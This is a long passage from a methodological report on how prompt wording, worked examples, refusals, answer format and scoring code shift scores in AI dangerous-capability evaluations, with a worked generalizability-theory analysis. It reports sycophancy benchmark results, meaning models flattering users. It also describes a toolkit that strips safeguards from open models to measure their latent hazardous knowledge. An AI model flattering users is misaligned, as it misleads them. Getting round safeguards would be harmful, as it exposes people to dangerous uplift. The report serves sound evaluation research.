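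The researchers then tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, and also varied the number of examples. Strong models scored about the same with examples as without them, or slightly worse, and the few gains were around 0.2 points. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, worked better as examples than the traditional ones but rarely led to higher scores than using no examples. The largest model in this part of the study, Qwen2.5-72B, did about as well when the researchers replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX", which suggests that it made little use of them.

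Weaker models, however, improved clearly with examples even under the corrected scoring. These included older models such as LLaMA2-7B and very small ones such as LLaMA3.2-1B. Cheng and colleagues think the examples supply reasoning steps that these models can't produce themselves. All the models tested reasoned because the prompt told them to. DeepSeek-R1 wrote examples but was not tested, so the result does not settle whether examples help or hurt a model trained to reason at length.

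Outside mathematics, the number of examples can still matter a lot. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images from materials science. With 16 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on one difficult part rose from 52.2% to 73.5%. Gemini-1.5-Pro's results were inconsistent and sometimes got worse as examples were added, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples. Using the same number of examples for all three models would have favoured some over others.

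Even recent models gain from examples when they have little or no room to reason. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave models a puzzle about positions in a network whose points were named after fruit. The researchers set reasoning to none or low and limited replies to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). Stronger models improved substantially as the number of examples rose from none to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%. The researchers told the models only to complete the pattern, so the examples probably also helped explain the task.

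Worked examples are therefore most worth testing when the task or the required answer is unfamiliar, when the model is weak, or when the evaluator restricts reasoning. Dangerous-capability evaluations often involve unfamiliar tasks or answers. Meta's model, for instance, sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong form, which a worked example might have prevented. A clear instruction and a scoring program that accepts reasonable variations may work just as well, and they avoid the risk that the choice of examples shifts the score.

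### Which examples, and in what order

In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight times each, with different worked examples each time, on two 100-question tests of common sense and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best and worst of the eight runs differed by 7 to 12 points, and the standard deviations were 2 to 4 points. So the choice of examples appears to affect the scores of at least some strong models, possibly including one trained to reason.

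Li and colleagues report that the best and worst runs differ significantly in all six cases, but their comparison makes this look more certain than it is. Eight runs form 28 pairs, so even if the examples made no difference, the most extreme pair would look significant at the 5% level about half the time. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance between two runs chosen beforehand. Four of the six p-values lie between 0.014 and 0.047, which is weak evidence for a pair picked out afterwards. The other two cases have gaps of 12 points and p-values below 0.001, which are hard to explain by chance.

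The same examples can help one model and hurt another. Across different example sets on the common-sense tests, most models' scores were only weakly correlated with each other, and those of Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B tended to move in opposite directions. Evaluators who compare a new model with others, as Meta did, can therefore favour one model even if they give every model the same examples.

The effect of example order is harder to assess. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) lists studies from 2021 onwards which found that the selection, order or composition of examples affects a model's predictions, but it gives no effect sizes. Sclar and colleagues kept the order fixed so that it would not affect their results. Li and colleagues changed the examples but did not isolate the effect of order. To separate the effects of selection and order, an evaluator would have to test several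 selections, each in several orders. With three examples from a pool of 20, there are 1,140 possible selections and six orders of each, so the orders are much easier to sample.

### Fresh conditions for every question

If all three worked examples happen to have the answer B, a model may become slightly more likely to choose B on every question. An evaluator can run the whole test again with other examples and average the results, but each extra run takes as much compute as the first.

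Li and colleagues propose instance-level randomization, which randomly draws new worked examples, instructions, layouts and option labels for each question. One question might come with examples about cooking and a short instruction, and the next with examples about sport and a longer instruction. If the conditions for one question bias the model towards B, those for the next have a good chance of biasing it towards another letter, so the effects tend to cancel within a single run.

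One check on this is how strongly the results on different questions move together when the conditions change. This correlation fell from 0.457 to 0.119 on Hellaswag and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande, the two common-sense tests. The variance of the individual answers hardly changed, which fits the idea that the gain comes from cancellation and not from steadier answers.

The usual approach needed about 6.5 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to two points, while the new one needed about three. The usual approach varied one condition, such as the examples, and kept the others fixed. The new one varied several conditions and also drew them afresh for every question. Part of the saving came from varying more conditions, which reduced the scatter in the experiment even without fresh draws for each question.

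Using fresh examples for every question also made model rankings steadier. Li and colleagues compared four open models and calculated an index of how often random conditions would put the worse of two models ahead. The index nearly halved on MMLU-Pro and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but fell by only about a tenth on Winogrande. These are all general tests, so the larger gain may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests.

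The method needs a supply of solved questions to use as examples, which would be a practical problem in biology or cyber evaluations. Setting aside some of TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions would shorten an already small test. An evaluator could instead use the other questions in the test as examples, but would have to leave out those about the same procedure, since they might give the answer away. A single run with fresh conditions also can't show how much any one wording matters, because each question is asked in only one wording.

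### When the model refuses

Models may decline to answer questions about weapons or attacks, and evaluators who mark a refusal as a wrong answer are then partly measuring willingness. Let *r* be the share of questions that the model refuses and *a* its accuracy on the rest. If the questions it refuses are no harder than the others, the score is

S = (1 − *r*) × *a*

A change in wording can change the refusal rate, *r*, without changing what the model knows. On TroubleshootingBench, a dangerous-capability evaluation, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If the adjustment simply removes refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the questions. With the same knowledge but a refusal rate of 43%, it would have scored about 36.2% before adjustment, just below the threshold of 36.4%. An instruction that made the requests sound more suspicious could conceivably raise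 refusals that much. OpenAI publishes both scores, so readers can see how much the result depends on refusals.

Refusals can also change from run to run when the wording stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how much chance affects the choice of words, and a seed is the starting point for the random draws. Another model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one kind of response.

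Larsen also found that, with temperatures pooled, a single Llama 3.1 8B run matched the most common of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. Using three runs raised agreement to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. With the temperature fixed, agreement with the most common of five responses ranged from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at the highest setting. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the runs being tested also help determine the most common response.

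The model judge caused some of the changes. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply five times at temperature zero for 154 requests, but the judge put identical replies in different categories for nine of them. The number of categories also affects the result. The average share of requests with changing responses falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals.

Larsen varied the sampling randomness and temperature but never reworded a request, so his figures describe only one way that refusals can disturb a score. He found that longer requests of several sentences tended to get less consistent responses from Llama, and that requests with words such as "bomb" or "hack" got more consistent ones. These correlations are weak, and they compare different requests instead of different versions of one request. His study also doesn't measure capability, so it can't show how much refusals lower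 a capability score.

How much the flips matter depends on how the evaluator combines runs. If the score is an average, they add chance variation, which more runs will reduce. If one success is enough, an occasional refusal has very little effect. For requests that a model fully answered at least once, Larsen estimates that a user would typically need only two attempts to get a full answer. Meta allowed ten attempts at each cyber challenge, so a model that refused half the time would still have made about five real attempts, but a model that refused a particular wording every time would have made none.

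## How much does the answer format change the result?

WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test that Meta and Amazon used, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46%.

The researchers needed a better measure because they were trying to build models with little knowledge of dangerous biology. They trained one small language model on ordinary text and others on text with documents about the subject removed. A model trained on the filtered text might score 46% because it still had a good deal of biological knowledge, or only because it had learned to choose the longest answer, which tends to be right.

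### Three versions of one biology test

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they showed three larger open models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three picked the right option on 405 questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions, which left a "robust" set of 868.

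The second version takes the options out of the prompt. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Guessing still scores 25%. The model can't compare the options, so questions with "all of the above" as an answer no longer work. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 such questions, which left 1,076.

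All scores in the table are percentages. The last two rows are models that O'Brien and colleagues trained themselves.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | Robust 868 | Answers scored separately, 1,076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
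| Unfiltered model | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Most strongly filtered model | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 |

Llama's score falls 26 points between the first column and the last, and most of that difference can't be due to the smaller set of questions. Even if Llama had answered all 197 dropped questions correctly, it would have scored 67% on the other 1,076 in the ordinary format, 21 points above its score when the options are hidden.

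The ranking of the models changes too. Llama leads Tulu on the full test and trails it in the last column, although both gaps are small enough to be chance. Gemma's eight-point lead over the unfiltered model is too large to be chance, but it disappears when the answer options are removed.

The change matters most for the filtered model. Its 39.9% on the full test is well above guessing, so an evaluator might conclude that some hazardous knowledge survived the filtering, but would conclude from 24.4% that none did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their models learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also checked whether filtering had left a model with too little practice at the format. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the robust score by about two points for both a filtered model and the unfiltered one, so lack of practice explains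 very little.

The 405 questions discarded to make the robust set were flawed, but they still measured a difference between the models. The unfiltered model scored 73% on them and the strongly filtered one 49%, a difference of 24 points, compared with only 8.5 points on the robust set. A model may need real knowledge to guess from the options. In the question about the dough that didn't rise, three of the four options make false claims about baking, so a baker could find the right one without reading the question.

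### The same questions with and without options

WMDP-Bio's versions contain different questions, and none requires a written answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares multiple choice with free text on 220 matched items. Its tests measure bias, truthfulness and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and it adds two controls, a sample of MMLU and ten factual questions about AI. None of these is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and Gringras says it is unclear whether format would affect tests of weapons knowledge in the same way.

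Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered every item in both formats. In each format, they answered once directly and once through a procedure that asks the model the whole question three times and merges the replies. This produced 4,400 records. Merging hardly changed the totals, so the table combines the direct and merged answers. It shows the percentage of answers that were safe or correct.

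| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Some of these samples are small. For the ten questions about AI, the 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. If the TruthfulQA items vary about as much, 30 of them would give an interval of roughly ±9 points, so the TruthfulQA gap could be chance. The same rough calculation gives ±6 points for sycophancy and ±7 for MMLU, and the gaps for both are larger than those margins.

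Of the five benchmarks, MMLU is the closest to a dangerous-capability test, because it measures what a model knows. All five models scored higher when they could see the answer options, by 7 to 11 points. Part of this gap comes from three questions that still referred to the options after being converted to free text. Without those questions, the gap in the direct condition falls from 8.8 points to 6.0. The effect can also be much larger. Gringras cites research by Myrzakhan and colleagues in which models scored about 25 points lower on average without the options.

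On sycophancy, the effect of format depended on the model. GPT-5.2's score rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, so GPT-5.2 ranks first in one format and Opus in the other. Gringras suggests that multiple choice shows the model the flattering answer, whereas in free text the model has to come up with an answer itself. On the bias test, the gap between the best and worst models was 6.7 points in multiple choice and 2.5 in free text.

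The scoring also differed between the two formats. A program extracted the letter from each multiple-choice reply, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the free text, so a lenient judge could have produced some of the gains. The judge can't have been equally lenient on every test, because MMLU scores fell, but each test had its own judging instructions, so the bias may have varied between tests. Another model reviewed 30 of the judge's decisions on the bias test and found none too lenient. Gringras acknowledges that it would be a stronger check to have people re-mark the answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. The gaps he reports therefore combine the effects of format and scoring, both of which an evaluator changes when switching formats.

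### When the options disappear on the way

Gringras started comparing formats after a puzzling result in his main experiment, which scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety tests. The models answered with and without a *scaffold*, software that gives a model instructions, tools or several steps in which to work. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the overall score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and then combines the answers.

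He recorded the prompts that passed between the steps. The answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 questions that entered the splitting step, but in at most five of the prompts at any one position after it. The final step was given the options again, but by then the model had done most of its work without them. Someone who saw only the question and the final letter would have mistaken this for an ordinary multiple-choice test.

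Gringras then put the options back into every prompt and ran 200 questions from the bias and truthfulness tests on five models. Four of them regained between 40% and 91% of the score they had lost under map-reduce, and Llama 4 Maverick regained nothing. The new prompts also told the models to consider the options, so that instruction may explain part of the recovery.

### How reliable is the average of four tests?

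The same experiment gives one of the few published reliability coefficients for a set of AI safety tests. Gringras ranked models by their average score over the four tests and four set-ups (three scaffolds and no scaffold), and estimated how well that ranking would hold if he had drawn different tests and set-ups. He used a *relative coefficient*, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of the variation in the models' averages reflects lasting differences between them.

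Gringras obtained 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Taken at face value, the estimate means that about three quarters of the variation in the averages comes from the particular tests and set-ups he used. But the interval is consistent with anything from a useless ranking to a very good one, largely because only five models had complete data. The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and falls to zero when the records he excluded as faulty are restored. He concludes that a single composite score should not decide whether a company deploys a model.

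Different models did well on different tests, and this was the largest source of variation, at 58.8%. We'd expect this when an average combines separate properties, since a model can be unbiased and still flatter its users. The coefficient doesn't measure the effect of answer format, because the calculation didn't include format as a condition.

### Effects that come from the scoring program

A scoring program can make a format look much harder than it is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* includes a test of five small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The models averaged 80% under four ordinary prompts, but 14% under a fifth that asked them to reason before answering. Each model lost between 72% and 88% of its original accuracy.

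The program had read only the first character of each reply. A model that reasons before answering tends to begin with a word such as "Let" or "First", so the program marked its reply wrong even when the letter at the end was correct. The researchers re-scored the same replies in two ways. Searching the text for phrases that announce a final answer raised the average to 75.5%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and letting the model write one more letter raised it to 80.8%, recovering 103%. The text search worked least well for Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit without announcing an answer.

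This fault was easier to notice than most because all five models had fallen below the 25% expected from guessing. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two commercial agent frameworks on the factual questions about AI. His program had counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which penalised the framework that replied in full sentences. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. In another case, reading the last answer letter in a reply instead of the first raised Llama 4's score on the bias test from 76.7% to 93.0%.

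He found the pronoun error by reading the raw replies, after his statistical checks had missed it. More runs would not have exposed it, because a fault in the scoring program shifts every run in the same way, as a fixed prompt wording does. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a fault that marks right answers wrong makes the model look safer than it is.

### Separating refusal from ignorance

Refusals cause a related problem, because they don't show whether the model could have answered correctly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in its multiple-choice scoring. The software tests open models before and after their safeguards are removed, using the biology, chemistry and cyber questions of WMDP. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first word of its reply and takes the most probable letter as the answer. The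 evaluator therefore gets an answer even when the model would most likely have written "I'm sorry".

Dombrowski and colleagues measure willingness separately, with 1,111 open-ended harmful requests and another model that judges whether each reply complies. They multiply the share of requests the model complies with by its accuracy on WMDP and call the result effective dangerous capability. A model that answers 70% of WMDP-Bio correctly and complies with 10% of the biology requests would have an effective capability of 7%. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 90%, the figure would be 63%.

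The product has a weakness because its two parts come from different formats. A model that knows no biology still gets 25% of WMDP right by guessing, so if it complied with every request, it would have an effective capability of 25% instead of zero. And if models answer fewer questions correctly without the options, as results on the WMDP-Bio versions suggest, multiple-choice accuracy overstates what they could write for an attacker. Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure limited. They would prefer realistic requests with expert answers, but they know of no such test and think publishing one could be dangerous.

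Taking the answer from the first word also gives the model no chance to reason. If a model normally works through a problem before answering, this method may greatly underestimate what it can do.

### Are formats samples of one test, or different tests?

An evaluator should average scores from two formats if format is a *random* facet, meaning that the conditions tested are a sample from a larger set to which the result should generalise. Wording is a random facet, for example, because an evaluator would happily replace "Choose the best answer" with another phrase. If format is a *fixed* facet, the result covers only the formats tested, and the evaluator should report a separate score for each.

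Format can arguably be treated as random. Evaluators often choose a format because it is easy to mark, and a company that says its model lacks dangerous knowledge presumably means that this is true however someone asks. On that view, a verdict that changes with the format is as unreliable as one that changes with the wording.

Averaging a model's scores across answer formats can hide differences that matter for judging the danger, because the formats test different abilities. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model can recognise a right answer among wrong ones, and free-text questions test whether it can produce one. Suppose model X scores 80% on multiple choice and 30% on free text, while model Y scores 55% on both. Both average 55%, but Y is much more useful to someone who has no idea where to start, while X is more useful to someone who already has four plans and wants to know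 which will work.

Answer formats also don't look like interchangeable samples in the data. Removing the options on MMLU lowered every model's score, whereas a change of wording would be expected to help some models and hurt others by small amounts. Testing more models or questions would measure that drop more precisely but wouldn't remove it. It's also hard to say what larger set the formats are a sample from. An evaluator can write hundreds of wordings but has only a handful of formats to choose from, and testing two or three gives a very poor estimate of how much formats vary in general.

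Correcting for guessing would help when comparing a format that has four options with one that has none, but it can't account for all the differences between formats. Both ways of asking the WMDP-Bio questions have the same 25% guessing rate, and Llama's scores still differ by at least 21 points.

It is therefore better to score each answer format separately and give each its own threshold. OpenAI's threshold of 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench comes from experts who took that test. It would mean little for a version with four options, where guessing alone would earn 25%, unless experts took that version too. The choice of format should depend on the danger being evaluated, just as Gekker and colleagues derive a threshold from the decision it will inform. If the concern is that a model could give a novice the instructions they need, a free-text score is more relevant, and a high multiple-choice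 score is a reason to run the free-text test.

Some smaller choices within a format are arbitrary. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and none is better than the rest. Gringras cites research in which reordering the options alone changed accuracy by 13% to 75%, so an evaluator should shuffle them and average the results. The same applies to labelling the options with letters or numbers. If an evaluator finds that the scoring program misread the replies, or that a prompt omitted the required answer format, they should correct the fault or drop the prompt, because averaging would carry the error into the final score.

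## How are the separate sources of variation estimated?

People who set exams faced this problem long before language models existed. A student's essay mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as on how well the student writes. Classical test theory treats the mark as a true score plus a single error term, so it can't separate the effects of a hard topic and a harsh marker. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and colleagues published *generalizability theory*, which splits the error by cause and estimates the size of each part. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is the usual reference.

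Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the method with an invented investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. The people are her *object of measurement*, and essay topics and raters are her *facets*. She first decides which topics and raters she would accept, and these make up her *universe of admissible observations*. She then runs a *G study*, in which a sample of raters mark essays by a sample of people on a sample of topics. This gives her a *variance component* for each source, which is its share of the variation in marks.

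Smith's component is 0.06 for topics and 0.02 for raters, so topics differ in difficulty more than raters differ in harshness. The component for the combination of person and topic is 0.15, against 0.04 for person and rater, so changing the topic affects people's ranking much more than changing the rater does.

### Which wordings count?

Brennan stresses that the investigator chooses the universe, and that someone who would accept different raters may find Smith's results of little use. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator has to decide which wordings count as the same test, and researchers differ on this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accepts only wordings that keep the task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method the same. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a wider universe, treating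 a plain prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates document retrieval as samples from the strategies people commonly use.

Messing's narrower universe suits a dangerous-capability evaluation better. Asking a model to reason step by step can make it more capable, so including such requests in the wording component would mix the effect of phrasing with the effect of extra help. Evaluators can test separately how much reasoning helps.

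Smith's design is *crossed*, because every rater marks every person on every topic. In a *nested* design, each level of one facet occurs with only one level of another. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures, so its questions are nested within procedures. Nesting makes some effects impossible to separate. If each item has its own wording, we can't tell whether an item looks hard because of the question or because of the wording. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, training material from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, describes a fully crossed G study as generally preferable for this reason.

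The evaluator also has to specify which facets are random and which are fixed. Messing treats items and wordings as random because the result should hold for other items and wordings he might have drawn. He treats temperature as fixed, comparing it to a dose that a researcher sets on purpose. Answer format is also better treated as fixed, since different formats test partly different abilities.

### The components for one AI model

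Suppose an evaluator tests one AI model on every combination of items, wordings and example sets. We can write the score for a single answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, as

X = μ + ν_i + ν_w + ν_e + ν_iw + ν_ie + ν_we + ν_iwe

Here μ is the model's average over the whole universe, and the evaluator wants to know this number. Each ν is a departure from that average, and the letters stand for item (*i*), wording (*w*) and example set (*e*). The departures are uncorrelated, so the variance of X is the sum of seven components:

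| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| σ²_i | Some items are harder than others |
| σ²_w | Some wordings give higher scores across the whole test |
| σ²_e | Some example sets give higher scores across the whole test |
| σ²_iw | A wording helps on some items and hurts on others |
| σ²_ie | An example set helps on some items and hurts on others |
| σ²_we | A wording works better with some example sets than with others |
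| σ²_iwe | Effects of one particular combination of all three, plus chance in a single run |

For example, telling the model that it is an experienced baker might improve its answers about dough and worsen its answers about jam. That would add to σ²_iw but might hardly change the total score. The variation measured by σ²_w, σ²_e and σ²_we does change the total score, and adding items doesn't reduce it.

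An evaluator who uses only one wording can't estimate σ²_w. NCME calls this "the problem of one" and warns that error estimates will be biased when a facet has only one condition. Most of Meta's dangerous-capability tests have this problem.

### Several AI models

When the evaluator tests several AI models, the models become the object of measurement, like the people in Smith's study. A crossed design with models, items, wordings and example sets has 15 components. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, has a design that also has 15 components. It crosses 300 people with two task positions, six text encoders and four scoring methods, which gives 14,400 scores.

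The model-by-wording component, σ²_mw, matters most for comparisons. Here are invented scores for two models, in per cent:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Model Q | 63 | 65 | 64 |
| Average | 61.5 | 68.5 | 65 |

Wording B raises the average score by seven points, but P gains 12 and Q gains two. Q therefore leads by three points under wording A, and P leads by seven under wording B. An evaluator who used only one wording would report a ranking that depends on which one it was. If both models had gained seven points, with each model's average across the two wordings unchanged, P would have led by two under either wording. The wording could then have affected whether a model crossed a threshold, but not the ranking.

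Wording can interact strongly with other factors even when it has almost no effect on average. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers, not whether they have dangerous capabilities. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the average barely changed.

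With only one AI model, the evaluator can't separate a wording's general effect from its effect specific to that model, so the estimated σ²_w includes both. This is fine for a verdict about that model, because both effects are in its score. But a σ²_w estimated on an older model may be wrong for a new one, even on the same test.

### A G study by hand

Suppose an evaluator gives one model 100 items in each of five wordings, with one run each and no worked examples, for a total of 500 answers. The model scores 57%, 60%, 67%, 67% and 69% under the five wordings, an average of 64%. If the threshold is 62%, the model scores below it under two wordings and above it under three.

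These five scores would differ a little by chance even if wording had no effect, so the evaluator can't use their variance as σ²_w. The classical method removes the chance variation by comparing *mean squares*, which are variances put on a common scale.

The squared distances of the five wordings' scores from 64 add up to 49 + 16 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 108. Dividing by four (the number of wordings minus one) gives 27 squared points, or 0.0027 when scores run from 0 to 1. Each score is an average over 100 items, so the evaluator multiplies by 100 and gets a mean square of 0.27 for wordings. The same calculation for the 100 item averages, multiplied by five, the number of wordings, gives a mean square of 0.71 for items. The evaluator then subtracts the item and wording effects from every answer, adds up the squares of what is left and divides by 99 × 4 = 396 to get a residual mean square of 0.11.

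If the evaluator repeated the study many times with new items and wordings, the mean squares would on average equal

- items: σ²_res + 5σ²_i
- wordings: σ²_res + 100σ²_w
- residual: σ²_res

Putting in the observed values and solving gives

- σ²_i = (0.71 − 0.11)/5 = 0.12
- σ²_w = (0.27 − 0.11)/100 = 0.0016
- σ²_res = 0.11

The variance between wordings is 0.0016, so the standard deviation is 0.04, or 4 points. The standard deviation of the five scores is larger, at 5.2 points, because it also includes chance variation.

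The residual of 0.11 combines the item-by-wording interaction with the chance in a single run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that one run can't separate them. If the model gets the dough question right under wording A and wrong under wording B, the difference may come from the wording or from chance.

Running each item twice in each wording separates run-to-run variance from the interaction between item and wording. If the two runs disagree for 12% of the 500 combinations, the run-to-run variance is 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, because scores of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.5 and two equal scores have a variance of zero. The remaining 0.05 of the 0.11 residual is the interaction. More runs can therefore reduce only a little over half of the residual.

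### How precise is the estimate?

An estimate of 4 points from five wordings is very rough. If the effects of wordings follow a bell curve, a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom describes how far the wording mean square tends to be from its long-run average. Four times the mean square, divided by that average, follows this distribution, so it lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of cases.

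The long-run average is therefore between 4 × 0.27/11.14 = 0.097 and 4 × 0.27/0.484 = 2.23. Subtracting the residual of 0.11 and dividing by 100 gives a range for σ²_w from just below zero to 0.021. So the standard deviation between wordings could be anywhere from 0 to about 15 points. (The calculation treats the residual as known, which does little harm because it rests on 396 degrees of freedom.)

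The next table shows the range that the same mean squares would give with other numbers of wordings.

| Wordings | 95% range for the standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 32 |
| 5 | 0 to 15 |
| 10 | 1.3 to 8.9 |
| 20 | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| 30 | 2.5 to 6.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten wordings, although even with 30, the upper end of the 95% range is more than twice the lower end. Adding items helps much less. An unlimited number of items would remove the random error from each of the five scores, but the scores would still come from a sample of only five wordings. If their standard deviation were exactly 4 points, the 95% range for the standard deviation across all possible wordings would be 2.4 to 11.5 points.

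The same reasoning applies to a real dangerous-capability evaluation. Meta's six system prompts gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.8 points on HPCT, its test on human pathogens. With only six prompts, that result is consistent with a true standard deviation between about 1.1 and 4.4 points. This range is rough because it ignores chance variation in the six scores and treats prompts that Meta picked deliberately as a random sample.

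A method can estimate a source of variation correctly on average and still give an imprecise estimate in a single study. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a plan to score 210 responses with three phrasings of the scoring instruction. In 200 simulated studies, the method estimated the variation due to phrasing correctly on average, but the paper acknowledges that three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate.

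The same limit applies to the number of AI models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on tests marked by a language model, notes that its error components are estimated with tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, while the variance between AI systems has only the number of systems minus one. For example, Gringras's reliability coefficient came from five models and has a very wide interval.

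### Negative estimates

A variance can't be negative, but the subtraction can give a negative result. If the wording mean square had been 0.09 instead of 0.27, the estimate would have been (0.09 − 0.11)/100 = −0.0002. Negative estimates are usually set to zero, and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does this, following Cronbach and colleagues and Brennan.

Setting the estimate to zero is reasonable, but an evaluator shouldn't report that wording has no effect. If the true standard deviation between wordings were 2 points, an evaluation with 100 items, five wordings and the same residual would produce a negative estimate about 43% of the time. A mean square of 0.09 is also compatible with a standard deviation of up to 8 points. The evaluator should publish that upper limit next to the zero.

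Replacing negative estimates with zero also makes the average across several studies too high, because the positive estimates are kept. Anyone pooling wording components from many evaluations therefore needs the original estimates or the mean squares.

### Missing cells

The formulas for mean squares assume that the model answered every item in every wording. Real data often have gaps, because a connection failed, the money ran out or the evaluator dropped refusals. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) can handle such data. It finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood slightly underestimates the components, because it treats the overall average as known when the evaluator has estimated it from the same data. REML corrects for this, which matters most when a facet has few conditions.

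NCME demonstrates REML with lmer, a function in the free statistics program R, and Messing uses the same function for language models. With complete data, REML and mean squares give almost the same estimates, unless the mean-squares estimate of a component would be negative. REML keeps components at zero or above, so a result of exactly zero needs the same caution as before. REML also doesn't compensate for a small sample, such as five wordings.

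In dangerous-capability evaluations, missing answers may be refusals, which can bias comparisons between wordings. Suppose wording B leads the model to refuse the 20 hardest of 100 items, and the evaluator records those answers as missing. If the model scores 24% on the hard items under the other wordings and 74% on the rest under every wording, its raw average is 64% under the other wordings but 74% under B. The ten-point difference comes entirely from leaving out the hard items.

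REML largely avoids this mistake, because the model's answers under the other wordings show that the 20 items are hard. But it assumes that, given the model's other answers, whether an answer is missing is unrelated to whether it would have been correct. If the model refuses mainly when it knows the answer, its score will be too low even after the adjustment. Statistical analysis can't detect this, so the evaluator still has to record refusals separately.

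### Right-or-wrong scores

So far, each wording effect has been the same number of points added to every item. This can't be quite right when answers are either correct or incorrect, because a wording that adds ten points to an item the model gets right half the time can't add ten points to one it gets right 95% of the time.

A *logistic mixed model* adds the effects on the scale of *log-odds* instead. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A wording that adds 0.2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 55%, 90% to 91.7% and 98% to 98.4%. The change in probability shrinks near 0% and 100%, and no item can go above 100%.

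This model also treats chance variation differently. We can picture each attempt as a hidden number, equal to the log-odds plus random noise, with the answer correct if the number is above zero. The noise must have a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, to produce the logistic curve. The evaluator doesn't estimate this residual variance from the data, but has to include it in the total when calculating the share that comes from wording.

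In the worked example, if the whole residual is chance, the variance components on the log-odds scale are roughly 8.5 for items and 0.13 for wordings. Wording then accounts for 0.13/(8.5 + 0.13 + 3.29), or 1.1% of the variance. On the points scale, its share is 0.0016/0.2316, or 0.7%. Because the same data give different percentages on the two scales, a percentage of variance means little unless the evaluator states the scale.

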